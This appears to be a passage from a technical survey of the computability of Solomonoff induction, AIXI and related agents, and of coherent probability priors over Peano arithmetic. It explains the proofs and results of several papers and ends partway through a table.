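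Solomonoff sketched a similar step for measures, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made it rigorous around 1970. Levin used machines that read fair coin flips and print bits they cannot erase. Each machine assigns every string x the probability ν(x) that its output begins with x. Some machines stop printing. For example, a machine might read one flip, then print zeros forever if it is heads, or print a single 1 and stop if it is tails. Its output begins with 1 half the time but never with 10 or 11. When ν(x0) + ν(x1) is less than ν(x) for some x, as it is here, ν is a *semimeasure* rather than a measure.

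A program can approach ν(x) from below by trying more and more sequences of flips and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to x. Young (2026) recalls in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the converse also holds. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine of this kind. Any table of rules defines a valid machine, so a program can list all these machines without testing whether they keep printing.

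Let U be a universal machine, which reads a code for a number i from its first few flips and then behaves like machine i. The *universal semimeasure* M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x. If the code for machine i is c bits long, U reads that code with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that machine i's output begins with x. M therefore dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Since U is also on the list of machines, M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

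M's regret against machine i is at most c bits. If a 100-bit program makes U print some infinite sequence, M's total log loss on that sequence is at most 100 bits. Each time M gives the wrong next bit the higher probability, its loss grows by at least one bit, so it makes at most 100 such mistakes.

The mistakes may come arbitrarily late, though. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that M's predictions converge more slowly than any computable function. Suppose the sequence is all zeros. The number 10^(10¹⁰⁰) has a short description, so some short program prints zeros up to that position and then a 1. M must assign some probability to this program until the position has passed. Any computable rate of convergence would eventually require an error smaller than the probability M assigns to such a program.

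These bounds also depend on which universal machine defines M. Switching machines changes each code length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. As Sterkenburg notes, for any given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be anything.

### The predictions are harder than the prior

M is lower semicomputable but not computable. If it were computable, its predictions would be too, and Putnam's construction would yield a computable sequence whose first t bits have probability at most 0.51ᵗ under M. Dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, which contradicts the upper bound for large t.

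A forecaster, however, mainly needs the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that at some stage the estimates are 0.008 for x1 and 0.010 for x, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If a slow program then prints x followed by a 0, adding 0.010 to the estimate for x alone, the ratio drops to 0.4. If another program then adds 0.020 to both estimates, the ratio rises to 0.7. The ratio still converges because M(x) is positive, so M's predictions are limit-computable.

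No program can approach them from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contains the first proof, and Sterkenburg found a much shorter one, which Leike later adopted.

Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability that M gives to a 1 after any string. Run it in parallel on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on. The sequence of all ones is computable, so M learns it, and the estimate for some string must eventually exceed 1/2. Since the estimates only rise, the true probability also exceeds 1/2. Write a 0 after that string, then search again in the same way, adding ones until the estimate exceeds 1/2, and write another 0. Repeating this gives a computable sequence, so M must learn it. But M infinitely often gives a 1 probability above 1/2 when the next bit is 0, which is a contradiction.

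The argument depends on the estimates never falling. If they merely converged, an estimate above 1/2 might later drop, so the construction could not safely write its 0. No program can approach the predictions from above either. Before any data arrive, the predicted probability that the sequence begins with x is M(x). Like the halting sum H, M(x) would be computable if a program could approach it from both below and above.

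So enlarging the class solved the problem for the prior but not for the predictions. The problem returns if the class is enlarged again to include every limit-computable predictor. Given any such predictor, a program with a halting oracle can carry out Putnam's construction and compute a sequence that defeats it. Levin's step still yields a semimeasure that programs with the oracle can approach from below, and Sterkenburg's proof still shows that the semimeasure's predictions need an even stronger oracle. These arguments repeat at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so an ordinary oracle only moves the problem to a higher level. Reflective oracles, which randomize some of their answers, are built to avoid this regress.

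Sterkenburg doubts that a merely limit-computable predictor is a usable method at all.

### Two ways to stop the leak

Some programs stop producing output, so M(0|x) + M(1|x) is always less than 1. M assigns the remainder to the possibility that the sequence has ended. An agent that knows more bits are coming will want the two probabilities to sum to 1.

Solomonoff's own remedy was to *normalize* M, which keeps the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 in the ratio M(x0) to M(x1) but rescales them to add up to 1. Another remedy is to discard the programs that cause the leak and count only those that print forever. The result is the *measure mixture* M̄, where M̄(x) is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that U prints x and at least n more bits. The total probability under M̄ starts below 1 but doesn't shrink as strings get longer, so dividing by a constant normalizes it.

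Leike and Hutter place all four versions in the arithmetical hierarchy:

| Version | Probability of a string | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit-computable, not approachable from below or above |
| Normalized M | Limit-computable, not approachable from below or above | Limit-computable, not approachable from below or above |
| M̄ | Pi-2, not limit-computable | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 |
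| Normalized M̄ | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 |

Normalizing M makes the probabilities of strings harder to compute. Normalized M is a true measure, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1. If a program could approximate each of these probabilities from below, it could also approximate each from above by subtracting the others from 1, and normalized M would be computable. Putnam's argument rules that out. The predictions stay at the same level of computability after normalization.

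M̄ is further from computable because computing it requires knowing which programs print forever. Whether M̄(x) exceeds a given fraction depends on a Pi-2 statement, which here has the form "for every n there is a stage at which enough programs have printed x and n more bits".

Leike and Hutter show that no simpler description is possible by encoding a Pi-2 set, such as the set of programs that halt on every input, in the probabilities. For each program n, they use a machine that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on each input in turn, printing another zero each time it halts. This machine prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input. They then design a universal machine that gives each of these machines a code n + 2 bits long. All other codes come in pairs, one running a program and the other running the same program with its output bits flipped, so each pair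 adds equally to the probability of a string and the probability of the string with its bits flipped.

For example, the output of program 3's machine begins with 11110, whose mirror image is 00001. If program 3 halts on every input, M̄ gives 11110 exactly 1/32 more probability than 00001. Otherwise, it gives them equal probability. Converging estimates of M̄ would therefore eventually determine which programs halt on every input, but no limit-computable procedure can do that. The proof covers only universal machines built in this special way, so the lower bounds for M̄ and its normalized form may not hold for others.

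### Patterns that fix only some of the bits

Every version of M learns computable sequences, but the versions differ on sequences that are only partly computable. Ease of computation is therefore not the only consideration when choosing a version for an agent.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. The practical counterpart is classification, where a learner sees a series of images of handwritten characters and predicts each label before seeing the correct one. A simple rule may connect labels to images even if no simple rule, or no computable one, generates the images. If the odd bits come from fair coin flips, the whole sequence has a computable distribution and the usual guarantee applies with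 probability one, but that guarantee does not cover particular noncomputable sequences. Hutter had asked several years earlier whether Solomonoff induction would still learn to predict the even bits in such sequences, and experts had been unable to answer.

To show that M can fail, Lattimore and colleagues first construct strings after which M assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence having ended. For a fixed number n, they start with the empty string z and compute increasing estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, they extend z by the other bit. Each extension excludes a branch with at least 2⁻ⁿ of the probability, so z stops growing after at most 2ⁿ extensions. From then on, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2⁻ⁿ. M(z) is much larger, because a program that contains n can print z as the construction proceeds. Encoding n takes only about 2 log₂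 n bits, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². Up to a constant factor, the probability that any bit follows z is therefore at most n² × 2¹⁻ⁿ, or about two in a million for n = 30.

Joining such strings end to end, for suitably chosen values of n, gives an infinite sequence in which the leak keeps recurring. Writing every bit twice creates the repetition pattern and preserves much of the leak. On the doubled sequence, M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

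Normalized M does converge to 1, and not just for repeated bits. The theorem covers any rule that a program can apply to every string, either predicting the next bit or abstaining, as long as the rule is always right on the sequence in question. The proof takes each program that makes U break the rule and cuts off its output at the first bit that does so. Each program then produces a single finite string and stops, like an ordinary program that halts. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine of the halting kind, given random input, prints exactly x and halts. Because of this cutoff, M's probability for x followed by the wrong bit is at most a constant times m of that string. Flipping a string's last bit changes m by at most a constant factor, so normalized M's error is at most a constant times m(y)/M(y), where y is x followed by the correct bit.

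In 2010 Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that this ratio goes to zero along every infinite sequence, and the theorem follows.

The failure of M is mild. Normalizing preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the two bits, so M also eventually assigns far more probability to the correct bit than to the other, though it still assigns some to the possibility that the sequence ends. The normalized and unnormalized predictions are both limit-computable, so normalizing doesn't make an agent less computable.

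The theorem extends to rules that fail to halt on some strings, provided they halt on every beginning of the actual sequence. For example, if a sequence lists programs that each print at least one bit, and each program is followed by the first bit it prints, normalized M learns to predict those bits. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that normalized M need not learn from a rule that runs forever when it makes no prediction. Such a rule could predict the 1s in the sequence that records which programs halt, and run forever on the 0s.

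### An infinite total error

If a k-bit program prints a sequence, then 1 minus the probability M assigns to each correct bit, summed over the whole sequence, is at most about 0.69k plus a constant. Whether something similar holds for partial patterns remained unknown, partly because Lempp and colleagues never published their proof. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give a new argument that does not rely on the unpublished proof and also yields rates.

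The problem can be treated as a game between two players. Each string x has a weight, equal to M's probability of x followed by a bit that breaks the pattern. The weights add up to at most 1, because a sequence can break the pattern for the first time in only one place. One player reveals the weights gradually and may only increase them. The other distributes probability over the tree of strings, also without ever decreasing it, and tries to keep the ratio of weight to probability small along every path.

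In the simplest version, the second player picks a number C and waits until some path contains C strings whose ratios all exceed 1/C. It then sends just enough extra probability down that path to lower one of the ratios to 1/C. Each unit of probability sent reduces the excess weight by one unit in total, 1/C at each of the C strings. The total weight is at most 1, so the player never needs more than 1 unit of probability. As a result, fewer than C ratios on any path exceed 1/C.

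Errors that obey this limit can shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... The squares of these numbers have a finite sum, but their own sum grows slowly without limit. Similarly, for normalized M and a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the sum of the squared errors is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially in k. The sum of the unsquared errors over the first N bits grows no faster than (log N)², apart from smaller factors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove that for some patterns this sum exceeds a constant times log N/(log log N)² on infinitely many strings, where N is the length of the string.

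The total error on a single infinite sequence can be infinite. In *The sum 2ᴷᴹ⁽ˣ⁾⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, Andreev and Kumok (2014) construct a sequence along which m(x)/M(x) goes to zero but has an infinite sum. If a 0 is inserted after every bit of that sequence, the pattern determines the inserted bits. But a program that prints x and halts is easily turned into one that prints the padded x with a 1 in place of the last 0. The error on each inserted bit is therefore at least a positive constant times m(x)/M(x), so the total error on the padded sequence is infinite. The original sequence need not be exotic, since it can record membership in a Sigma-1 set.

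Their proof shows that the trouble arises because M has to be approximated from below. If the first player had to place all the weights at once, the second could split the probability at each branch in proportion to the weights beyond it, and the sum would never exceed 1. The first player wins by waiting until the second has committed probability, then adding weight where the second has placed little. A halting oracle would reveal the final weights in advance, and Andreev and Kumok use one to define a measure P for which the sum of m(x)/P(x) stays below 1 along every sequence.

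In classification, if a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only polynomially in k, roughly as k³. The proof sorts the possible classifiers by majority vote, so each time the true classifier disagrees with the majority, at least half of the other remaining classifiers are eliminated. But the sum of the unsquared errors can still diverge, even for a classifier that labels every input 0.

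Bauwens and Kuznetsov trace this last defect to M having to predict the inputs as well as the labels. They compare M with an *online* universal semimeasure, which takes each input as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its total error on the labels is at most about 0.69k plus a constant, without normalization. AIXI models its environment with a semimeasure of this type.

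## How close to computable is AIXI?

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

### Planning with a universal prior

At each step t, the agent takes an action a and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Actions and percepts each come from a finite set. The history h records all actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* maps each history to the next action.

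An environment specifies the probability of each percept, given the actions so far. AIXI's prior covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, including environments that may stop producing percepts. It gives each one a positive weight, and more weight to those with shorter programs. The weighted mixture of these environments, ξ, plays the role that M plays in Solomonoff induction.

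The agent's life has no last step, so AIXI multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γₜ. The discounts have a finite sum, and Γₜ is the sum of those from step t onward. If h ends just before step t, its value is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(hae)] / Γₜ

Here ξ(e | h, a) is the probability, updated on h, that action a brings percept e. r is the reward in that percept, and hae is the history extended by the new action and percept. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bracket divided by Γₜ is the average of the next reward and the next value. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum.

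Such an action always exists. Two policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value, because later rewards are heavily discounted, and a compactness argument then shows that some policy is best. Without discounting, a best policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent first presses a button. Waiting one more step to press always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best.

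### Two buttons of nearly equal value

The recursion never reaches a last step, but the infinite horizon alone doesn't prevent a program from approximating the value. Suppose the agent knows its environment, the environment never stops producing percepts, and a program can compute the probabilities. If the discount halves at each step, everything after the first ten steps contributes less than 1/1000 to the value. A program can therefore search ten steps ahead and ignore the rest, or search further for more accuracy.

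Choosing the best action is harder. Suppose the environment shows the agent a number n and offers two buttons, left and right. The environment then runs program n, one program step per time step. If the program halts and prints the name of the button the agent pressed, the agent receives a reward of 1 at that moment. There are no other rewards.

If program n has not halted within ten steps, both buttons have values between 0 and 1/1000. If it has not halted within twenty, both values are below 1/1,000,000. If the program never halts, the values are equal and either button is optimal, but no finite simulation can confirm this. If it halts at step ten billion, only one button is optimal.

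No program can pick an optimal button for every n. If one could, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own number, prints the name of the button the first did not pick, and halts. A halting oracle would settle each case, so an optimal policy is limit-computable. An agent willing to lose 1/1000 can simulate ten steps and, if the program has not halted, press either button.

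AIXI does not know its environment, and its universal prior makes the values themselves noncomputable. Each value is a ratio whose numerator sums discounted rewards, each weighted by the probability under ξ of the history that leads to it, and whose denominator is the probability of the history so far times Γₜ. A program can approach the numerator from below, because finding more probability and searching further ahead both add nonnegative rewards. If the discounts are also lower semicomputable, it can approach the denominator from below too. The ratio of these approximations may rise and fall, as it does for Solomonoff's predictions, but it converges, so AIXI's values are limit-computable.

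Deciding whether two limit-computable values are tied can be harder than the halting problem. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* with essentially this environment. The agent again sees a number n. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the agent presses the left button, the environment draws a hidden number i, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If program n halts on input i, the agent also gets a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise, it receives no further percepts.

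Once a simulation shows that program n halts on inputs 0, 1 and 2, the left button is worth at least 7/8. Simulating further inputs may raise this bound to 15/16, 31/32 and so on. Left is worth as much as right only if program n halts on every input, which is a Pi-2 question. An agent that prefers left in a tie would answer that question correctly for every n, so its policy cannot be limit-computable. The argument depends on the tie-breaking rule, because an agent that prefers right could always press right and be optimal.

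### Settling for nearly the best

A policy is *ε-optimal* if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the maximum. Such a policy doesn't have to detect ties. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the two buttons' values, and changes its choice only when the other button leads by more than 0.05. If the true values are 0.700 and 0.701, the button with the higher estimate may keep changing forever. But once both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the program can change its choice at most once more. Its final choice is worth at most 0.07 less than the better button, and using smaller margins at later steps keeps the total loss below any chosen ε.

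Leike and Hutter prove that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. The permitted loss ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

### Rewards before the end of the world

These results use the recursive definition of value. Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI used a different, *iterative* definition. For a fixed policy in an environment ν, the two definitions are, apart from division by Γ₁:

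- Recursive: Σₖ Σ γₖrₖ ν(e₁…eₖ)
- Iterative: limₘ Σ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) ν(e₁…eₘ)

The inner sums run over all percept sequences of the given length. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it. The iterative definition multiplies it by the probability of surviving to step m, and then lets m grow. The two agree if percepts never stop, but if they may stop, the iterative definition ignores every reward in a history that ends.

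In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a reward of 0.01, followed by zeros forever. The iterative value of the first action is 0, so the agent takes the second and gives up 99% of the available reward.

The iterative definition is also harder to compute. Searching further ahead can only raise the recursive numerator, but it can lower the iterative one by revealing that some histories end. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 at each step as long as program n halts on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the environment ends at the first input on which the program runs forever. The iterative value is high if the program halts on every input and zero otherwise, so even an approximate comparison with a safe alternative would be enough to decide whether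 the program always halts, which is a Pi-2 question. M̄, the version of Solomonoff's prior that counts only programs that print forever, has the same defect.

Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds:

| Agent | Which rewards count | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive AIXI | All, discounted | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| Recursive AIXI | Up to a fixed lifetime, undiscounted | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
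| Iterative AIXI | All, discounted | Delta-4 | Delta-3 |
| Iterative AIXI | Up to a fixed lifetime, undiscounted | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Either, under either definition | Delta-2 | Computable |

The iterative definition adds a level only when the horizon is infinite. With a fixed lifetime m, there is no limit to take, so the nonmonotone search is not needed. The last row assumes computable discounts and an environment that never stops producing percepts.

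### Death or ignorance

Whether the recursive definition is right depends on what the missing probability means. It is usually read as the chance that the agent dies and receives nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading, since the probability may be missing only because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then assumes the worst continuation, and the resulting expected value is a *Choquet integral*.

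If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward and the two readings agree. Otherwise they can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, which adds another 2/3 and makes action 2 the better choice, at 4/3.

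Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function over whole histories. If the utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, the best achievable Choquet value at the start is lower semicomputable, not just limit-computable. Under the death reading this can fail, for example when rewards are negative. But the stronger result doesn't extend to AIXI's choices. Updating on a history involves a division, which often destroys lower semicomputability, as it does for Solomonoff's predictions. An agent can skip the division because the divisor is the same for every action, but it must still compare two values that it can only approximate from below, without knowing how much further either will rise. Wyeth and Hutter therefore note that their theorem does not directly improve on the limit-computable ε-optimal agent.

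### How much of this is known to be necessary?

AIXI with an infinite horizon is incomputable whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter prove this with another diagonal argument. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows that policy and reward 1 at every step after its first departure. The mixture would give this environment some weight, say 1/1000. While acting in it, AIXI would learn that its own policy gets no reward, and the policy's expected value would eventually fall below 1/1000. But this environment assigns probability 1 to every percept AIXI receives there, so its weight would never drop below 1/1000, and any departure in it has value 1. Departing would then have an expected value of at least 1/1000, more than following the policy, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI maximizes expected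 value.

The known lower bound for ε-optimal policies covers only specially built machines. On one such machine, the agent must choose between a safe reward of 1/2 forever and a reward of 1 forever that it receives only if a given program halts. The two actions always differ in value by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of optimal solves the halting problem.

For exactly optimal recursive AIXI, Delta-3 is an upper bound that nobody has shown to be tight. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their Pi-2 argument for the recursive definition uses one particular environment, not the universal mixture. Adding the other environments would usually break an exact tie. If some universal machine never produced ties, AIXI on that machine would be limit-computable, because estimates of unequal values eventually stay in the right order.

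These results concern policies that must do well after every history. If only the value at the start matters, a finite table is enough, as it is for a fixed lifetime. If the discount halves at each step and there are four possible percepts, a table of 349,525 entries covers AIXI's first ten actions and comes within 1/1024 of its value. Again, this doesn't give a way to fill in the table.

### Optimal by its own prior

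AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which it is optimal, and point out that other agents may do better in particular environments. AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it does not necessarily learn what untried actions would lead to.

That makes the choice of universal machine far more important than it is for Solomonoff induction, where a bad machine adds at most a constant to the total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy π. They take an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and pays 0 forever once it departs. Call it ν. The new mixture is

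ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no evidence changes their relative weights. The expected value of departing from π is at most ε/(1 + ε), because only ξ can give any reward after a departure. If ε is 0.01, this bound is about 0.0099. As long as the expected value of following π stays above 0.01, the agent follows π and never learns whether departing from it would have been punished.

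Let π be the policy of doing nothing. As long as the expected reward from doing nothing stays above ε, the resulting AIXI does nothing. This agent is well defined and maximizes expected reward under its prior, but it does not act well and, with an infinite horizon, is still not computable.

The same construction undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter score a policy by its expected reward under a universal mixture, so AIXI gets the top score if it and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can also get nearly the maximum score if the measure uses a suitable machine.

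A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this definition, so it doesn't help either. If another policy does better somewhere, the two must choose different actions after some history. An environment can replay that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other, so the other policy does worse there. This environment is computable even if the original policy is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

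Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs would not always rule out the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one, and the standard machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if π is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

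### Agents that explore more

AIXI explores only when its prior leads it to expect more reward from exploring. Laurent Orseau proposed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. An *entropy-seeking* agent prefers percepts that are hard to predict, so random noise can distract it. An *information-seeking* agent prefers percepts that it expects to change its beliefs about the environment.

With a finite, computable horizon, Leike and Hutter place entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents at the same levels as recursive AIXI: Delta-3 for optimal policies and Delta-2 for ε-optimal ones. With an infinite discounted horizon, the general bounds are one level higher, because expected entropy or information may fall as the horizon grows.

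These agents need the normalized mixture. Suppose two environments are equally likely. With probability 0.1, one action brings percept 0 in the first environment and percept 1 in the second; otherwise it brings no percept. Another action brings percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments. Without normalization, the actions' entropy scores are about 0.43 and 0.5, so an entropy-seeker takes the second action, from which it learns nothing. Normalizing fixes this without raising the level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

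Tor Lattimore's agent *BayesExp* switches between seeking information and seeking reward. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero with probability one in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, so the known bound on its computability is Delta-3. Leike and Hutter replace these policies with ε-optimal ones, where ε shrinks over time. The resulting agent is limit-computable and has the same guarantee.

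In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. The updated weight of each environment is a ratio of two numbers that can be approximated from below, and an ε-optimal policy for the sampled environment is limit-computable, so a version of the agent that uses such policies can be limit-computable too.

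These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap where every action gives a reward of 0 has no shortfall from then on. BayesExp may even take exploratory actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubt that its kind of optimality is a good standard for an intelligent agent.

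## Can a computable prior respect arithmetic?

Solomonoff induction and AIXI assign probabilities to strings of bits and percepts, but scientists also want probabilities for general claims, such as "every raven is black" or "this equation has no whole-number solution". Carnap, the target of Putnam's diagonal argument, proposed assigning probabilities directly to the sentences of a formal language. Putnam demanded that the language of any such system be rich enough to formalize empirical science. He also demanded that the probabilities be accessible, since he thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take formalizing empirical science to require at least the language of arithmetic. They measure accessibility by level in the arithmetical hierarchy, with computability as the ideal.

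*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms, and refutable if its negation does. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some sentences are neither, provided the axioms are consistent, which this section assumes. A probability assignment P is *coherent* with PA if it meets two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 for every provable sentence φ.
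- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever "φ and ψ" is refutable.

It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), so every refutable sentence has probability 0.

Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that an agent with coherent probabilities is *logically omniscient*. For example, a long enough calculation would settle the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so PA proves what it is and a coherent agent is already certain of it, whereas most people would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10. A coherent agent is unsure only about sentences that PA leaves open. Its uncertainty amounts to a probability distribution over the *models* of PA, the structures in which the axioms are true. One model is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The others, called nonstandard, also contain elements larger than every ordinary number.

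### No program separates the provable from the refutable

Suppose a program could compute a coherent P. We could then build a separator that takes any sentence, computes its probability to within 1/4, and outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The separator always halts, and it outputs "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Its output for other sentences doesn't matter.

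The recursion theorem lets us write a program Q that uses its own text. Q runs the separator on the sentence "Q prints 0", then prints 1 if the answer is "yes" or 0 if the answer is "no", and halts.

PA proves the outcome of any computation that halts, because a proof can go through the steps. If the separator outputs "yes", Q prints 1, so PA refutes "Q prints 0" and the separator should have output "no". If the separator outputs "no", Q prints 0, so PA proves the sentence and the separator should have output "yes". The separator therefore cannot exist, and neither can a program that computes P.

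This argument assumes very little about the prior's coherence. It also rules out any computable assignment of probabilities that keeps provable sentences above 2/3 and refutable ones below 1/3, even one that covers only sentences about what programs print.

### The Gaifman condition

*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) gives the best-known framework for probabilities over a rich language. It adds empirical predicates, such as "toss n lands heads", to the language of arithmetic. Every possible world contains the same ordinary numbers and the same arithmetical facts, but the tosses may land differently. A sentence true in every world has probability 1.

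The *Gaifman condition* connects general claims to their cases:

P(some x has property A) = limₙ P(0 has A, or 1 has A, …, or n has A)

For a fair coin, the probability of at least one head is 1/2 after one toss, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three, so "some toss lands heads" must have probability 1. The corresponding rule for "every" uses "and" instead of "or". If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the probability of all heads is 3/4 after one toss, 5/8 after two and 9/16 after three. These probabilities approach 1/2, so "every toss lands heads" must have probability 1/2.

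Under this condition, the probabilities of sentences without "some" or "every" determine all the others. The condition also helps an agent learn. Gaifman and Snir extend Lévy's convergence theorem to sentences, showing that as basic facts accumulate, the agent's probability for any sentence almost surely approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence probability 0 can never change its mind about it, so Gaifman and Snir call its prior dogmatic about that sentence. They prove that making a definable prior less dogmatic requires moving it higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

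### Truth has no arithmetical definition

This framework gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Anyone who could define the prior could therefore define arithmetical truth.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Number the sentences, and suppose some formula T holds of exactly the numbers of the true ones. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence L that is true exactly when T does not hold of L's number. If L is true, T holds of its number, so L is false. If L is false, T does not hold of its number, so L is true. Either case is a contradiction, so there is no such T. (A sentence about an agent's own probabilities can cause similar trouble.)

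Every set in the arithmetical hierarchy has a defining formula, so arithmetical truth lies above all the levels. Even a program with an oracle for any one level could not compute a prior that assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic.

Gaifman and Snir knew this and measured a prior's complexity only on combinations of basic empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 does not". The fair-coin prior is computable by that measure. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language Putnam wanted, because the definition no longer covers arithmetical sentences. Covering sentences up to some fixed level would keep the prior definable, but a computable prior could then cover only sentences that a finite check can settle.

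The remedy has to both drop the Gaifman condition and change the worlds. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows if every world contains only the ordinary numbers, so dropping it alone is not enough. And if we admit every model of PA but require only coherence and the Gaifman condition, the prior must still equal truth in the ordinary numbers.

The proof is by induction on the arithmetical hierarchy. If a finite calculation can settle a sentence, PA proves or refutes it, so it has the right probability, 1 or 0. Next, suppose each case of "some x has A" has the right probability. The probability of the whole sentence is the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its cases. If the number 7 has A, every disjunction that includes 7 has probability 1, so the limit is 1. If no number has A, every finite disjunction has probability 0, so the limit is 0. A sentence of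 the form "every x has A" is equivalent to the negation of one beginning with "some", so it also gets the right probability. Repeating these steps covers every arithmetical sentence.

One example is the claim that PA is consistent, which means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. For each number, PA proves that it encodes no such proof, so each case has probability 1. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole claim probability 1, although Gödel showed that PA cannot prove it.

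### Completing the theory one sentence at a time

Without the Gaifman condition, coherence depends only on what PA proves. Mercier and colleagues show that this brings the prior down to the limit-computable level. They build on Solomon Feferman's observation from 1960 that PA can define a complete theory containing its own theorems, meaning a consistent theory that settles every sentence. List all the sentences and go through them in order. If the theory so far refutes a sentence, add its negation. Otherwise, add the sentence itself. If the list begins with the six sentences below, the construction goes as follows:

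| Sentence | Refuted so far? | What the theory gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes | 2 + 2 ≠ 5 |
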